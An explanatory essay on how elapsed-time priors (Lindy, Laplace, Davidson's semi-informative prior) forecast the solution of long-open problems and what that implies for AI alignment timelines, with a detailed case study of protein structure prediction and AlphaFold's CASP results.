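# Long-unsolved scientific problems that fell suddenly to new methods, and what they imply for forecasts about AI alignment

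## How time without success is used to forecast a solution

Some scientific problems stay open for decades or centuries and then fall within a few years to a method that earlier attempts lacked. The usual examples are protein structure prediction (working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence), the board game Go (writing a program that beats the best human players) and Fermat's Last Theorem, which Pierre de Fermat wrote down around 1637 and Andrew Wiles proved in 1994. A forecaster who knew only how long people had failed at these problems could have applied a standard rule of thumb. It would have given protein structure prediction and Go, each open for about half a century, a chance of roughly 2% in the year they fell. It would have given Fermat's Last Theorem about 3% for the entire decade before it was proved.

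If a forecaster gives a problem a 2% chance of being solved within a year and it is then solved, the forecast wasn't necessarily mistaken. Across fifty such problems, the forecaster should expect about one to be solved each year. Any rule that counts only years will look worst just when a long-unsolved problem is solved. It still matters whether counting years was a sensible way to arrive at 2%, because the same reasoning could be applied to a problem with a deadline.

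The problem is alignment: making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a multinational expert review, it remains unclear whether existing research directions will suffice as systems improve. People try to forecast a date because a solution that arrives after the systems that need it is not much use. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company gave a new team four years to solve the core technical challenges, on the grounds that AI much smarter than humans could arrive within the decade. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 218 forecasters put the chance that the company will declare success by the end of June 2027 at 1%, in answer to the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*.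 (That question is narrower than whether anyone will have solved alignment by then.)

A forecaster with no better information might start from an elapsed-time prior, an estimate based mainly on how long the problem has gone unsolved. Several methods convert that time into a probability, and their estimates differ by more than one might expect.

### Hazard rates and the Lindy estimate

These forecasts are based on the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that someone solves a problem that is still open. If a forecaster knows that a problem has a constant hazard rate of 3%, it has a 3% chance of being solved next year whether it has been open for two years or two hundred, just as a radioactive atom's chance of decaying doesn't depend on its age. Elapsed time can affect the forecast only if the hazard rate changes or is unknown.

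For research problems nobody knows what it is, and the simplest response is the Lindy estimate: a problem open for n years has an even chance of staying open for at least n more. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, sets out the mathematics. If that even chance is to hold at every age, the chance of surviving from year n to year n+m has to be n/(n+m). The chance of a solution within the next m years is what remains:

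**Lindy: m/(n+m)**

The physicist Richard Gott reached the same formula by treating the present as a random moment in a thing's total lifetime. *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, gives Gott's rule in general form: the future lasts between a and b times as long as the past with probability 1/(a+1) − 1/(b+1). Setting a to 0 and b to m/n gives m/(n+m). The post is hostile to drawing precise probabilities from so little data.

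Ord recounts that Gott tested his method on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within Gott's 95% interval. This result is less impressive because the interval is so wide. For a problem that has been open for 20 years, it runs from about six more months to 780 more years.

Ord also shows that the Lindy estimate, if made at every age, is too high as often as it is too low for any kind of lifespan. This holds even for people, for whom the method is plainly bad. It gives a five-year-old another five years and a ninety-year-old another ninety, which are huge errors in opposite directions. So a good average record over the whole life of many problems would not show that the estimate is any good for one problem at one date.

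### Laplace's rule

In Pierre-Simon Laplace's model, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance p of success. To represent ignorance about p, the model treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first trial. Failures shift belief toward lower values. After n failures and no success, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n+2).

To look further ahead, one multiplies the chances of continued failure. These are (n+1)/(n+2) for next year, (n+2)/(n+3) for the year after, and so on. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (n+1)/(n+m+1) as the chance of m more failures. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

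**Laplace: m/(n+m+1)**

This is the Lindy formula with one extra year in the denominator. Ord explains the resemblance by pointing out that the true chance of success per year stays fixed in Laplace's model, but each failure is evidence that it was low all along. "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed," as Ord puts it. Someone who uses Laplace's rule on alignment has to accept only that twenty failed years are what one would expect if the problem were hard, not that it is getting harder.

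### Davidson's semi-informative prior

Laplace's rule is too optimistic at the start of a project. With no failures on record, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of work and 91% within ten. Tom Davidson describes this problem in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. The report forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI by 1966. That was unreasonable even on what people knew in 1956, since very ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. A forecaster who starts far too optimistic and then updates only on failures will still be too optimistic decades later.

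Davidson's repair is to keep Laplace's machinery and let the forecaster choose the starting point. The result, a semi-informative prior, takes four inputs.

- **The first-trial probability, f**, is the chance of success assigned to the first year of work, before anyone has seen a failure. Laplace's rule fixes it at one half.
- **The start date** settles how many failures to count. It should mark the beginning of serious effort, so that earlier failures carry little information.
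- **The definition of a trial** can be a calendar year, but it can also be a fixed percentage increase in the total research done or in the computing power used.
- **The number of virtual successes** controls how fast the forecaster gives up on f as failures come in. With f at 1/100, a hundred failures cut the estimate for the next year to 1/200 if this number is 1, but only to 1/110 if it is 10. Davidson finds the second response too sluggish and mostly uses 1.

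With one virtual success and a trial of one year, the chance of a solution in the next m years after n years of failure is:

**Semi-informative: m/(n+m+1/f−1)**

The term 1/f−1 can be read as the number of imaginary failures that the forecaster adds to the record before work begins. Laplace's f of 1/2 adds one. An f of 1/50 adds 49, which also implies even odds of success within the first 49 years.

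If a problem has been open for 20 years, the Lindy estimate of the chance that it will be solved in the next 10 is 10/30, or 33%. Laplace's rule gives 10/31, or 32%, and the semi-informative prior with f = 1/50 gives 10/79, or 13%. The table also shows ten-year forecasts for a problem that has been open for other lengths of time, and for a lower value of f.

| Chance of a solution in the next 10 years | No failures yet | After 20 years | After 60 years |
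|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy | 100% | 33% | 14% |
| Laplace | 91% | 32% | 14% |
| Semi-informative, f = 1/50 | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| Semi-informative, f = 1/300 | 3.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

In the bottom row, twenty years of failure barely change the forecast of someone who starts at 1/300, which falls from 3.2% on the first day to 3%. Davidson similarly concludes that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence for a low probability, and that anyone who wanted to go much below 5% for the period to 2036 had to have expected, before the field began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. For alignment, twenty years without a solution can justify lowering a forecast from 91% to 32%, but a forecast of 3% rests mostly on the choice of f.

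Davidson estimates f from reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the one at hand. The class Davidson considers most relevant is ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Eleven successes of this general kind had a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, Davidson lowers the estimate and gets 1/300 on a conservative reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person's estimate could differ by a factor of three or more. The 1/50 in the worked example is the optimistic end of a rough range that was meant for a different problem.

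The figure of 20 years is also illustrative, because alignment research has no agreed founding date. The choice of start date affects some rules more than others. Assuming 10 years instead of 20 raises the Lindy estimate from 33% to 50%, but raises the semi-informative estimate with f at 1/50 only from 13% to 14%. Whether a change of method should restart the count is a separate question.

Counting research effort instead of years can make a larger difference. Davidson's central estimate for the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when each calendar year counted as a trial, and 8% when each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years did. Under the second definition, a field goes through about 70 trials each time its cumulative work doubles, however quickly that happens. Most of the trials in a fast-growing field may therefore be recent or still to come, which a count of calendar years doesn't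 show.

### Why the unit of time should not matter

Another defect of Laplace's rule is that its answer depends on the length of a trial, which is easy to miss when one always counts in years. Before any work on AGI has been done, the rule gives an 83% chance of achieving it in the first ten years of work if a trial lasts two years, 91% if a trial lasts one year and 99% if a trial lasts a month, even though the facts about the world are the same in each case.

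Sevilla and Erdil's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Epoch AI, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. They disagree because assuming that every value of p is equally likely means something different for a decade than for a year.

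Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to divide time into ever smaller trials and take the limit. If T years have passed without success, the chance of a success in the next t years becomes t/(T+t), which is the same as the Lindy formula. For the next 10 years after 20 without success, Laplace's rule gives 25% with decades as trials, 32% with years and about 33.3% with days. The choice of unit therefore matters little once the record is long, though it matters a great deal when the record is short.

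This removes the dependence on units, but the forecasts are as optimistic as before, or slightly more so. Sevilla and Erdil explain why. They wanted a prior that expressed total agnosticism about the rate, but when they applied one to an event that had never happened, it gave the event zero chance of ever happening. To get a usable answer, they had to add a virtual success, as Laplace in effect did. They warn that the rule is a poor guide wherever there is good reason to expect a long wait, and they suggest semi-informative priors for such cases. Davidson's method also avoids the problem of units. If the forecaster fixes the chance of success over some longer period, say 10% in the first 20 years, then switching from years to months lowers f and raises the number of trials, and the two changes cancel.

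### What all three rules assume

Whatever the inputs, a run of failures is evidence about next year only because the model assumes that past and future trials have the same unknown chance of success.

There are reasons to doubt the connection even without any dramatic breakthrough. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that the share still open over time closely fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. An exponential curve means a constant hazard rate, here about 1/170 a year. If every conjecture shared that rate, the chance of a proof in the next ten years would be about 6% for a conjecture of any age, and the length of the wait would carry no information. (The sample consists of conjectures that people remember, which may bias it.)

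The hazard rate could also be rising as tools improve. If it grows in proportion to the age of the field and only its scale is unknown, Ord's result implies that after 20 years of failure, the chance of a solution in the next 10 years is about 56%, rather than the 33% given by the simple rule. Old problems still have longer expected waits than young ones, as in the Lindy effect, but the waits are much shorter than that rule implies. If the rate grows exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears.

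Laplace's urn model assumes that one can try again after every failure, which may not hold for alignment. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI) is difficult because mistakes are lethal as well as because time is short. If that is right, some failures would prevent any further attempts, and a forecast of when alignment will be solved would have to include the chance that such a failure happens first.

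Every elapsed-time prior depends mainly on the assumption that past years of failure are informative about future years. That assumption is reasonable as long as next year's attempts are of the same kind as last year's.

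## What a change of method does to the forecast

A new method makes past attempts a weaker guide to future ones. But the sudden solution of an old problem doesn't prove that counting years was the wrong way to forecast it, because sudden solutions also happen when the chance of solving a still-open problem stays the same from year to year.

Suppose mathematicians pose a thousand problems on the same day, and each has a 1% chance of being solved in every year it stays open. After 300 years, about 50 are left. About five of those will be solved in the next decade, although their yearly chance is still 1%. A historian who studied only those five would find centuries of failure followed by a sudden solution every time. To show that the yearly chance had risen, the historian would need either more solutions than a 1% rate predicts or signs of progress before the solutions came.

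In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia's list, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were open. They found the data roughly consistent with conjectures being settled at a constant rate of 1% a year, but they put little trust in the result. Several other distributions fitted about as well, and over the same centuries the number of mathematicians grew and their methods improved, which could hide the true pattern.

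Mathematicians kept inventing methods throughout the period, so a rate of 1% a year already includes the chance of an unforeseen one. A forecaster who raises this rate to allow for breakthroughs is counting them twice.

The same is true of base rates from the experimental sciences. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, examined 533 discoveries that won Nobel prizes and classed 149 of them as new methods or tools. Ten general tools, including the electron microscope and X-ray diffraction, each led to at least four later prize-winning discoveries. Any average over twentieth-century science includes their effects.

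However, a forecaster who knows that a suitable method has just arrived for a particular problem has information that the base rate does not include.

### A two-stage model

A simple model separates the wait for a method from the wait for a solution. A suitable method arrives at a constant rate a, and the problem cannot be solved until it does. After that, the problem has a constant hazard rate h of being solved.

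The problem can still be open at time t in two ways. The method may not have arrived, which has probability e^(−at). Or it arrived at some earlier time s and has failed to produce a solution in the t−s years since. Adding up that second possibility over every s from 0 to t gives a·(e^(−at) − e^(−ht))/(h−a). The sum of the two is:

**Chance of still being unsolved at time t: (h·e^(−at) − a·e^(−ht))/(h−a)**

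If a = 0.01 and h = 0.1, the method takes 100 years to arrive on average and the solution another 10. (These values are illustrative, though a was chosen to match the rate for conjectures.) For a problem whose method has not arrived, the chance of a solution in the next ten years is about 3.5%. Once the method has arrived, the chance is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

A forecaster who can't tell whether the method has arrived should give a probability between the forecasts for the two cases. In this model, about one in ten of the problems that have stayed open for many decades already has the method it needs, but nobody has made it work yet. The forecast for a problem that has been open that long is therefore 90% of 3.5% (the forecast without the method) plus 10% of 63% (the forecast with it), or about 9.5%.

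| What the forecaster knows about an old problem | Chance of a solution in the next 10 years |
|---|---|
| The method has not arrived | 3.5% |
| Nothing either way | 9.5% |
| The method has arrived | 63% |

A constant hazard rate of 1% a year also gives 9.5%. The base rate is right on average across old problems, but far too high for most of them and far too low for the rest.

In this example, the base rate mostly measures how often methods arrive. Halving h would raise the average wait from 110 years to 120, while halving a would raise it to 210. So when h is much larger than a, a long record of waiting times is very little help in estimating h, which is the only rate that matters once the method exists.

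We may not be able to tell from the record that there were two stages. With these numbers, the overall hazard rate starts at zero, reaches 0.85% a year after 20 years and is almost exactly 1% after 50. It differs noticeably from a constant rate only in the first few decades, and Hisano and Sornette suspect that their list is missing many of the conjectures that were resolved within a few decades.

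Some evidence suggests that discoveries follow closely on new tools. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), a survey of more than 750 major discoveries, found that those usually attributed to luck came shortly after the tool that made them possible, such as the discharge tube that revealed X-rays. We would expect this pattern if h were much larger than a. But a sample of discoveries leaves out the problems on which people tried a new tool and made no progress, so it can't give an average value for h. Many of the lucky discoveries were also of things nobody had been looking for, which makes them a poor guide to problems that people had worked on for decades.

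The model also assumes that one method is enough, but a hard problem may need several advances in sequence. Davidson simulated this for AGI, holding fixed the chance of success in the first 100 years. Requiring a sequence of steps lowered the chances in the early decades, but after about 50 years the yearly probability was within a factor of two of the simple model's. The difference was this small because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps are left, and there might be only one.

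Knowing what is left to solve can change the forecast a lot. After 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success in the next 16 years. If the goal turns out to have three independent requirements, all still unmet after those 64 years, Davidson's figure is 0.8%. A new method that meets one of them would raise the forecast, but it would still be far below the 63% in the table.

### Restarting the clock

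When a new method appears, forecasters can't be sure it is the right one, and they have to decide how to count the earlier years of failure. One option is to move Davidson's start date to the arrival of the new method and count failures only from then.

Suppose a problem has been open for 20 years and people have used the new method for the last two. Restarting the clock cuts the number of failures from 20 to 2. The effect on a ten-year forecast depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability f:

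| Chance of a solution in the next 10 years | 20 failures counted | 2 failures counted |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace (f = 1/2) | 32% | 77% |
| f = 1/5 | 29% | 63% |
| f = 1/50 | 13% | 16% |
| f = 1/300 | 3.0% | 3.2% |

With one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 1/f), where n is the number of failures so far and f is the chance of success in the first year. Under Laplace's rule, f is 1/2, and a restart that cuts n from 20 to 2 raises the chance from 1/22 to 1/4. With f at 1/50, the same restart raises it only from 1/70 to 1/52, because most of the forecaster's doubt was there before any work began and a restart doesn't remove it.

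The jump to 77% therefore comes mainly from the 50% chance of success that Laplace's rule gives the first trial. Years of failure gradually lower that chance, and restarting the count for a new method returns it to 50%, whatever the method is.

The same thing happens in Davidson's estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036. He compares a start in 1956 with a start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. The later start raises the estimate from 12% to 19% if f is 1/50, and from 4.2% to 4.8% if f is 1/300. If f is 1/1000, the estimate is 1.5% with either start.

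So a restart alone changes the forecast little for anyone who already thought the problem was hard. To get a large change, the forecaster also has to choose a higher f, which means believing that the new method makes the problem easier. A count of years can't support that belief. In the example, restarting the clock gives 16% if f stays at 1/50 and 63% if f rises to 1/5.

### When the method may not suit the problem

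The forecaster usually isn't sure that the method suits the problem. A mixture can represent this doubt by giving some weight to the possibility that it does and the rest to the possibility that it doesn't.

The inputs in this example are illustrative. The new method arrives after 18 years of failure, and the forecaster gives a 30% chance that it suits the problem. If it does, the forecaster counts time from the method's arrival, with f at 1/5. If it doesn't, the forecaster keeps counting from the original start, with f at 1/50. Two more years then pass without a solution.

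If the method suits the problem, the chance of two failures in a row was 4/5 × 5/6, or 67%. If it doesn't, the chance was 67/68 × 68/69, or 97%. The failures are less surprising if the method is unsuitable, so the weight on its being suitable falls:

**0.3 × 0.67 / (0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.97) ≈ 23%**

The chance of a solution within ten years is now 62.5% if the method suits the problem and 12.7% if it doesn't. Given a 23% chance that it does, the overall forecast is about 24%, roughly twice what it would be based only on how long the problem has been open.

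The weight shouldn't stay at 30%, which would give 28%, because Davidson shows that fixed weights lead to contradictions. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a button never makes a sound and a 50% chance that it makes one on half of all presses. If you keep those weights fixed, you will give each press a 25% chance of making a sound, and so give three silent presses in a row only a 42% chance. But three silent presses must be at least as likely as permanent silence, which you gave a 50% chance.

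Changing one input at a time shows what the 24% depends on:

| Change to the example | Chance of a solution in the next 10 years |
|---|---|
| No change | 24% |
| Initial weight of 10% instead of 30% | 16% |
| Initial weight of 50% instead of 30% | 33% |
| f = 1/2 if the method suits, instead of 1/5 | 21% |
| f = 1/10 if the method suits, instead of 1/5 | 22% |
| f = 1/300 if it doesn't suit, instead of 1/50 | 16% |
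| Problem open for 10 years instead of 20 | 25% |

The forecast depends mostly on the initial weight. Halving the problem's age changes it by about one percentage point. The value of f for a suitable method also matters little, because two effects nearly cancel. A higher f makes success more likely if the method is suitable, but it also makes two years of failure stronger evidence that it isn't. With f at 1/2, two years of failure cut the weight from 30% to 13%.

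### Keep the clock, restart it or mix

Keeping the old clock gives the new method no weight, while restarting it with a higher f gives the method full weight. A mixture of the two gives it partial weight. There are reasonable arguments for each choice.

The best argument against restarting the clock when a new method arrives is that most fields have had promising methods before. Suppose a field got one every five years for 20 years, and a forecaster restarted Laplace's rule each time. The rule gives a 5/6 chance of success within the first five years, so this forecaster would have put the chance of four failures in a row at 1 in 1,296. Someone who kept the original clock would have lowered their estimate after each failure. This argument is strongest when a method's newness is the only reason to expect it to work.

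On the other side, years of failure shouldn't count against researchers who have something essential that their predecessors lacked. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so one could date the search for AGI from 5000 BC. With f at 1/50, Davidson finds that doing so would lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 0.23%, which is absurd, since nobody in the Bronze Age could have built a thinking machine. In the two-stage model, too, failures before the method arrives carry no information about h.

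Instead of restarting the count, forecasters can take the less drastic step of giving the old years less weight. Davidson weighted each year before 1956 by world population, economic growth or technological progress, which reduced almost 7,000 years to between about 140 and 220 trials. Forecasters could do the same for years spent on a weaker method if they had a reasonable way to choose the weights.

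A mixture is useful because it raises the forecast when a new method arrives and lowers it again if no solution follows. In the example, the ten-year forecast is 31% on the day the method arrives. If no solution comes, it falls to 24% after two years, 19% after five and 15% after ten, when the forecast without the new method would be 11%. A forecaster who was too hopeful about the method therefore corrects most of the error within a decade.

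The initial weight is a guess, and changing it can produce almost any forecast. But keeping or restarting the clock also means choosing a weight, either 0% or 100%, and those are usually harder to defend than 30%. A mixture seems the best default once there is a specific method to assess. If there is only a general expectation that something will turn up, the old clock already allows for that.

### What would justify a restart

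Good reasons for a restart come from evidence about the method. The most direct evidence is a leading indicator, which is a sign, seen before the solution, that the hazard rate has risen. It might be steady improvement on a measured version of the problem, or the solution of a part that no earlier method had solved. The sign's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the method suits the problem than if it doesn't. In the example, a sign that is three times as likely would raise the weight from 23% to 47% and the ten-year forecast from 24% to 36%. A sign that is ten times as likely would raise the forecast to 50%.

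Sometimes the indicator is good enough to replace the count of years. Davidson's example is the number of transistors on a chip, which rose so steadily for decades that forecasters could extend the trend to predict when it would pass a given threshold. The absence of signs can also change a forecast. If present systems are so far from AGI that it can't arrive within five years, Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%.

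Solutions to many similar problems at once are another good reason to revise the forecast. If a hundred similar problems each have a 1% chance of being solved in a year, about one should be solved each year, so a single success is no sign that anything has changed. If the problems are independent, the chance of ten or more being solved in the same year is about one in 13 million. That many solutions would be strong evidence that a shared change of method had made many of the problems more likely to be solved. AI seems to have had this effect in mathematics, where, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), models solved over half of the research-level First Proof problems.

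It can still be hard to decide when to start counting a new method's years of failure. Quanta Magazine quotes Pushmeet Kohli, Google DeepMind's vice president of science, as saying that the company had been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018. Dating the method from then, rather than from the first burst of results, adds several years of failure to the count.

A cluster of solutions does not show that a new method will work on every problem in the group. If the method solves ten problems out of a hundred in its first year, it has also failed on ninety, perhaps because the ten were unusually well suited to it. Before disregarding the earlier years of failure on one of the ninety, a forecaster would need some reason to think that it resembles the ten.

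## Protein structure prediction: evidence from blind tests

Progress in protein structure prediction is unusually well documented because an independent contest has measured it every two years since 1994. We can therefore check whether there were early signs of the solution and how well forecasters interpreted them.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long and built from twenty common kinds. In a cell, the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can measure this shape, but a difficult protein may take them years. In his 1972 Nobel lecture, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued that the amino acid sequence is enough to determine the shape. If so, a computer should in principle be able to predict the shape from the sequence. The problem of making that prediction is often dated to 1972.

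### The contest and its score

The organisers of the CASP contest (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not published, and give the competing teams only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to return a structure, and automatic servers have three days. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) describe the test as blind on both sides, because teams can't see the answers and the independent assessors don't know whose predictions they are scoring. This makes it hard for a team to tune its method to known answers or to report only its successes.

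The main score is GDT_TS. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom is within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place. They do the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and take the average:

**GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8)/4**

If 40% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 70. A random structure scores 20 to 30. Above about 50, the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75, many of the atomic details are too. Because the measured structures contain errors, the organisers treat a score above about 90 as competitive with experiment.

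Some targets have always been fairly easy because a related protein with a known structure can serve as a template. The hardest, which CASP calls free modelling targets, have no detectable relative of this kind, and progress on them stopped for a long time.

### A decade of little progress

Scores rose quickly in the first few rounds, though from a very low level. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019) describes the next ten years as a period of relative stagnation in free modelling, which ended with the 2014 and 2016 rounds.

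At least one early prediction was strikingly accurate. The Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* shows a model from the sixth CASP, in 2004, that was built without a template and came within 1.5 ångströms of the measured structure. But the method couldn't do this reliably, and a single excellent prediction is weak evidence of average accuracy across all targets. A forecaster looking for leading indicators might have wrongly concluded from this result that the problem was nearly solved.

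### How correlated mutations reveal contacts

The stagnation ended when researchers learned to use information from evolution. Many species have their own version of the same protein, and these versions fold into nearly the same shape even where their sequences differ. Researchers arrange the sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, in which each row is one version and each column is one position in the chain.

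The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's account of the 2020 conference, explains why the table contains information about shape. Suppose two amino acids are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein, where the attraction between their opposite charges helps hold the shape together. If a mutation makes the negative one positive, the two repel each other and the protein may no longer fold. A second mutation that makes the other one negative restores the attraction. Over millions of years, their columns in the table therefore tend to change together.

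Co-evolution methods look for columns in an alignment of related protein sequences that change together, and infer that those positions touch in the folded protein. With enough correct contacts, a program can search for a shape that satisfies them all.

If position A in a protein touches position B, and B touches C, then A and C will also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. Comparing two columns at a time can't distinguish this indirect correlation from one caused by contact. Fitting a statistical model to all the pairs at once separates the two, because it leaves between A and C only the correlation that their links through B don't explain.

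The other difficulty is the amount of data needed. A chain of 200 amino acids has 19,900 pairs of positions, and each pair can take 400 combinations of amino acids. With only a few dozen sequences, many positions will seem to change together by chance. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the minimum at several hundred suitable sequences, and AlQuraishi notes that alignments often had 100,000 or more.

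In 1994, researchers proposed using evolution to predict contacts. AlQuraishi traces the modern statistical approach to 1999, when its inventors could test it only in simulation because no available family of sequences was large enough. Versions that worked on real proteins appeared between about 2009 and 2013, after the number of known sequences had grown exponentially.

But more data didn't help by itself. CASP measures the precision of contact predictions, which is the share of a method's most confident predictions that are right. For a chain of 200 amino acids, it uses the top 40 predictions between positions far apart in the chain. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that precision stayed at about 20%, or 8 right out of 40, from 2000 to 2014, despite many new sequences. In 2016 it rose to 47%,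 which the organisers attribute mainly to the proper treatment of indirect correlations. In 2018 it reached 70% because of deep neural networks.

The two-stage model in the previous section assumes that a method arrives on a particular date. In protein structure prediction, the idea, the statistics and the data arrived separately over about fifteen years. Someone who dated the method's arrival to 1994 would have counted two decades of failure as evidence against an idea that was sound but incomplete.

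### AlphaFold in 2018

The neural networks were convolutional networks, which came from image recognition. One can draw a protein's contacts as a grid, with a row and a column for each position and a mark wherever two positions touch. A convolutional network can learn from known structures what such grids look like, then use the whole grid to correct doubtful contacts instead of judging each pair separately. AlQuraishi credits a 2016 paper from Jinbo Xu's group with deep learning's first real impact on the problem. The same group later switched from predicting contacts to predicting distances, which give more information about the shape.

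DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered CASP for the first time in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, built on both ideas and worked in three steps.

1. A network hundreds of layers deep took information from the alignment and estimated how far apart each pair of amino acids was. The estimate was a set of probabilities, such as a 10% chance that the distance was between 4 and 4.5 ångströms.
2. The program combined these probabilities into a single function of the chain's shape. Leaving out some corrections, the function was **V = −Σ log p(d)**, where d is the distance between two amino acids in the current shape, p(d) is the probability the network gave to that distance, and the sum covers every pair. V is low when the distances are ones the network considered likely.
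3. The program adjusted the shape in small steps, each of which lowered V, until it could go no lower.

The full version also accounted for distances that are common in proteins generally and added some terms from physics. According to AlQuraishi, DeepMind's team started with more complicated ways to build the structure and found halfway through the contest that this simple descent was enough.

AlphaFold came first in free modelling, and the best models now scored above 60 even for the hardest targets. AlQuraishi calculated that accuracy had improved about twice as fast as in the preceding rounds. Other groups had also improved, because many of them were using deep learning and co-evolution too. By the end of 2018, two separate measures had risen sharply, and researchers understood the reasons for the increase.

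### AlphaFold 2

For the next round, DeepMind replaced the system instead of refining it. The first AlphaFold's network learned to predict distances, but a separate procedure built the structure, so training couldn't correct the network for errors in the final shape. The predicted distances could also contradict one another. If point A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A can't be 20 from C, but the network could predict all three distances.

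AlphaFold 2 is an end-to-end network that takes in sequences and produces atom positions, so training can adjust every part of it to reduce the error in the final structure. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes its two main parts. The first, the Evoformer, works directly on the alignment of related sequences instead of a statistical summary of it. It also keeps a table of information about each pair of amino acids, and repeatedly uses the alignment and the table to improve each other. The second part turns the result into a three-dimensional structure. The program then passes its output back through the network several times to improve it.

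The Evoformer uses attention, a technique also used in language models, instead of convolutions, which mainly combine neighbouring entries in a grid. Attention lets a network learn which pieces of information are relevant to each other, however far apart they are. This suits proteins, where amino acids at opposite ends of a chain may touch. DeepMind also built some facts about protein geometry into the network, which reduced what it had to learn from the roughly 170,000 structures then publicly available.

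### The result in 2020

At the fourteenth CASP, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4. Kryshtafovych and colleagues judged models to be competitive with experiment for about two thirds of the 96 targets. For the hardest targets, the trend line for the best models ended at about 85, up from just above 60 in 2018.

CASP ranks groups by adding up their z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations better or worse than average each prediction is. AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0, and the next group's was 90.8. Other groups achieved a higher GDT_TS than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

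The Oxford Protein Informatics Group recounts that the targets were the hardest up to that time, judged by their similarity to known structures, so easy targets don't explain the result. Human help doesn't explain it either, because although DeepMind's researchers intervened in a few predictions, Jumper and colleagues later automated those steps and got equivalent accuracy.

Some experimenters learned from the predictions. One laboratory found a mistake in its own structure by comparing it with AlphaFold's model, and corrected it. Another had spent about two years trying to solve the structure of a membrane protein, and solved it within hours of receiving the model.

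### What a forecaster could have expected in 2018

At the end of 2018 the problem had been open for 46 years since Anfinsen's lecture. Laplace's rule gives 2/49, or about 4%, for a solution in the next two years. A forecaster could have defended several other starting dates:

| Start of the clock | Years of failure by the end of 2018 | Laplace's rule, next 2 years | Semi-informative prior with f = 1/50, next 2 years |
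|---|---|---|---|
| 1972: Anfinsen's lecture | 46 | 4% | 2.1% |
| 1994: first CASP | 24 | 7% | 2.7% |
| 2011: co-evolution methods work on real proteins | 7 | 20% | 3.4% |
| 2016: deep learning improves contact prediction | 2 | 40% | 3.8% |

As in the earlier examples, the starting date makes a large difference only under Laplace's rule. When f is 1/50, the forecast stays below 4% whichever date is chosen.

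The blind-test scores were much more informative than the number of years the problem had gone unsolved. In 2019 AlQuraishi extended the recent trend in scores, including AlphaFold's result, and found it conceivable that the mean GDT_TS would reach about 85 in around five years, which would arguably solve the problem of predicting a protein's overall fold. Laplace's rule, counting from 1972, gives a chance of just under 10% that the problem would be solved in five years. A forecaster who thought the trend had even a 40% chance of continuing would have put the chance of a solution about four times as high.

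Extrapolating the trend still underestimated progress. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), a blog post written just after the conference, AlQuraishi recalls expecting predictions to get the overall fold right by 2022, but to score above 90 on most targets only in the late 2020s. Even after hearing that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, AlQuraishi guessed a median score of about 80. The actual median was 92.4, reached two years after the 2018 contest. AlQuraishi thought the original forecast looked about right for the second-best group, so the error was mostly in predicting what DeepMind would do.

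Counting research effort instead of years wouldn't have made the 2020 jump much easier to predict, because the jump doesn't seem to reflect a sudden increase in the field's total effort. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought that the other contestants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but had divided them among many competing groups.

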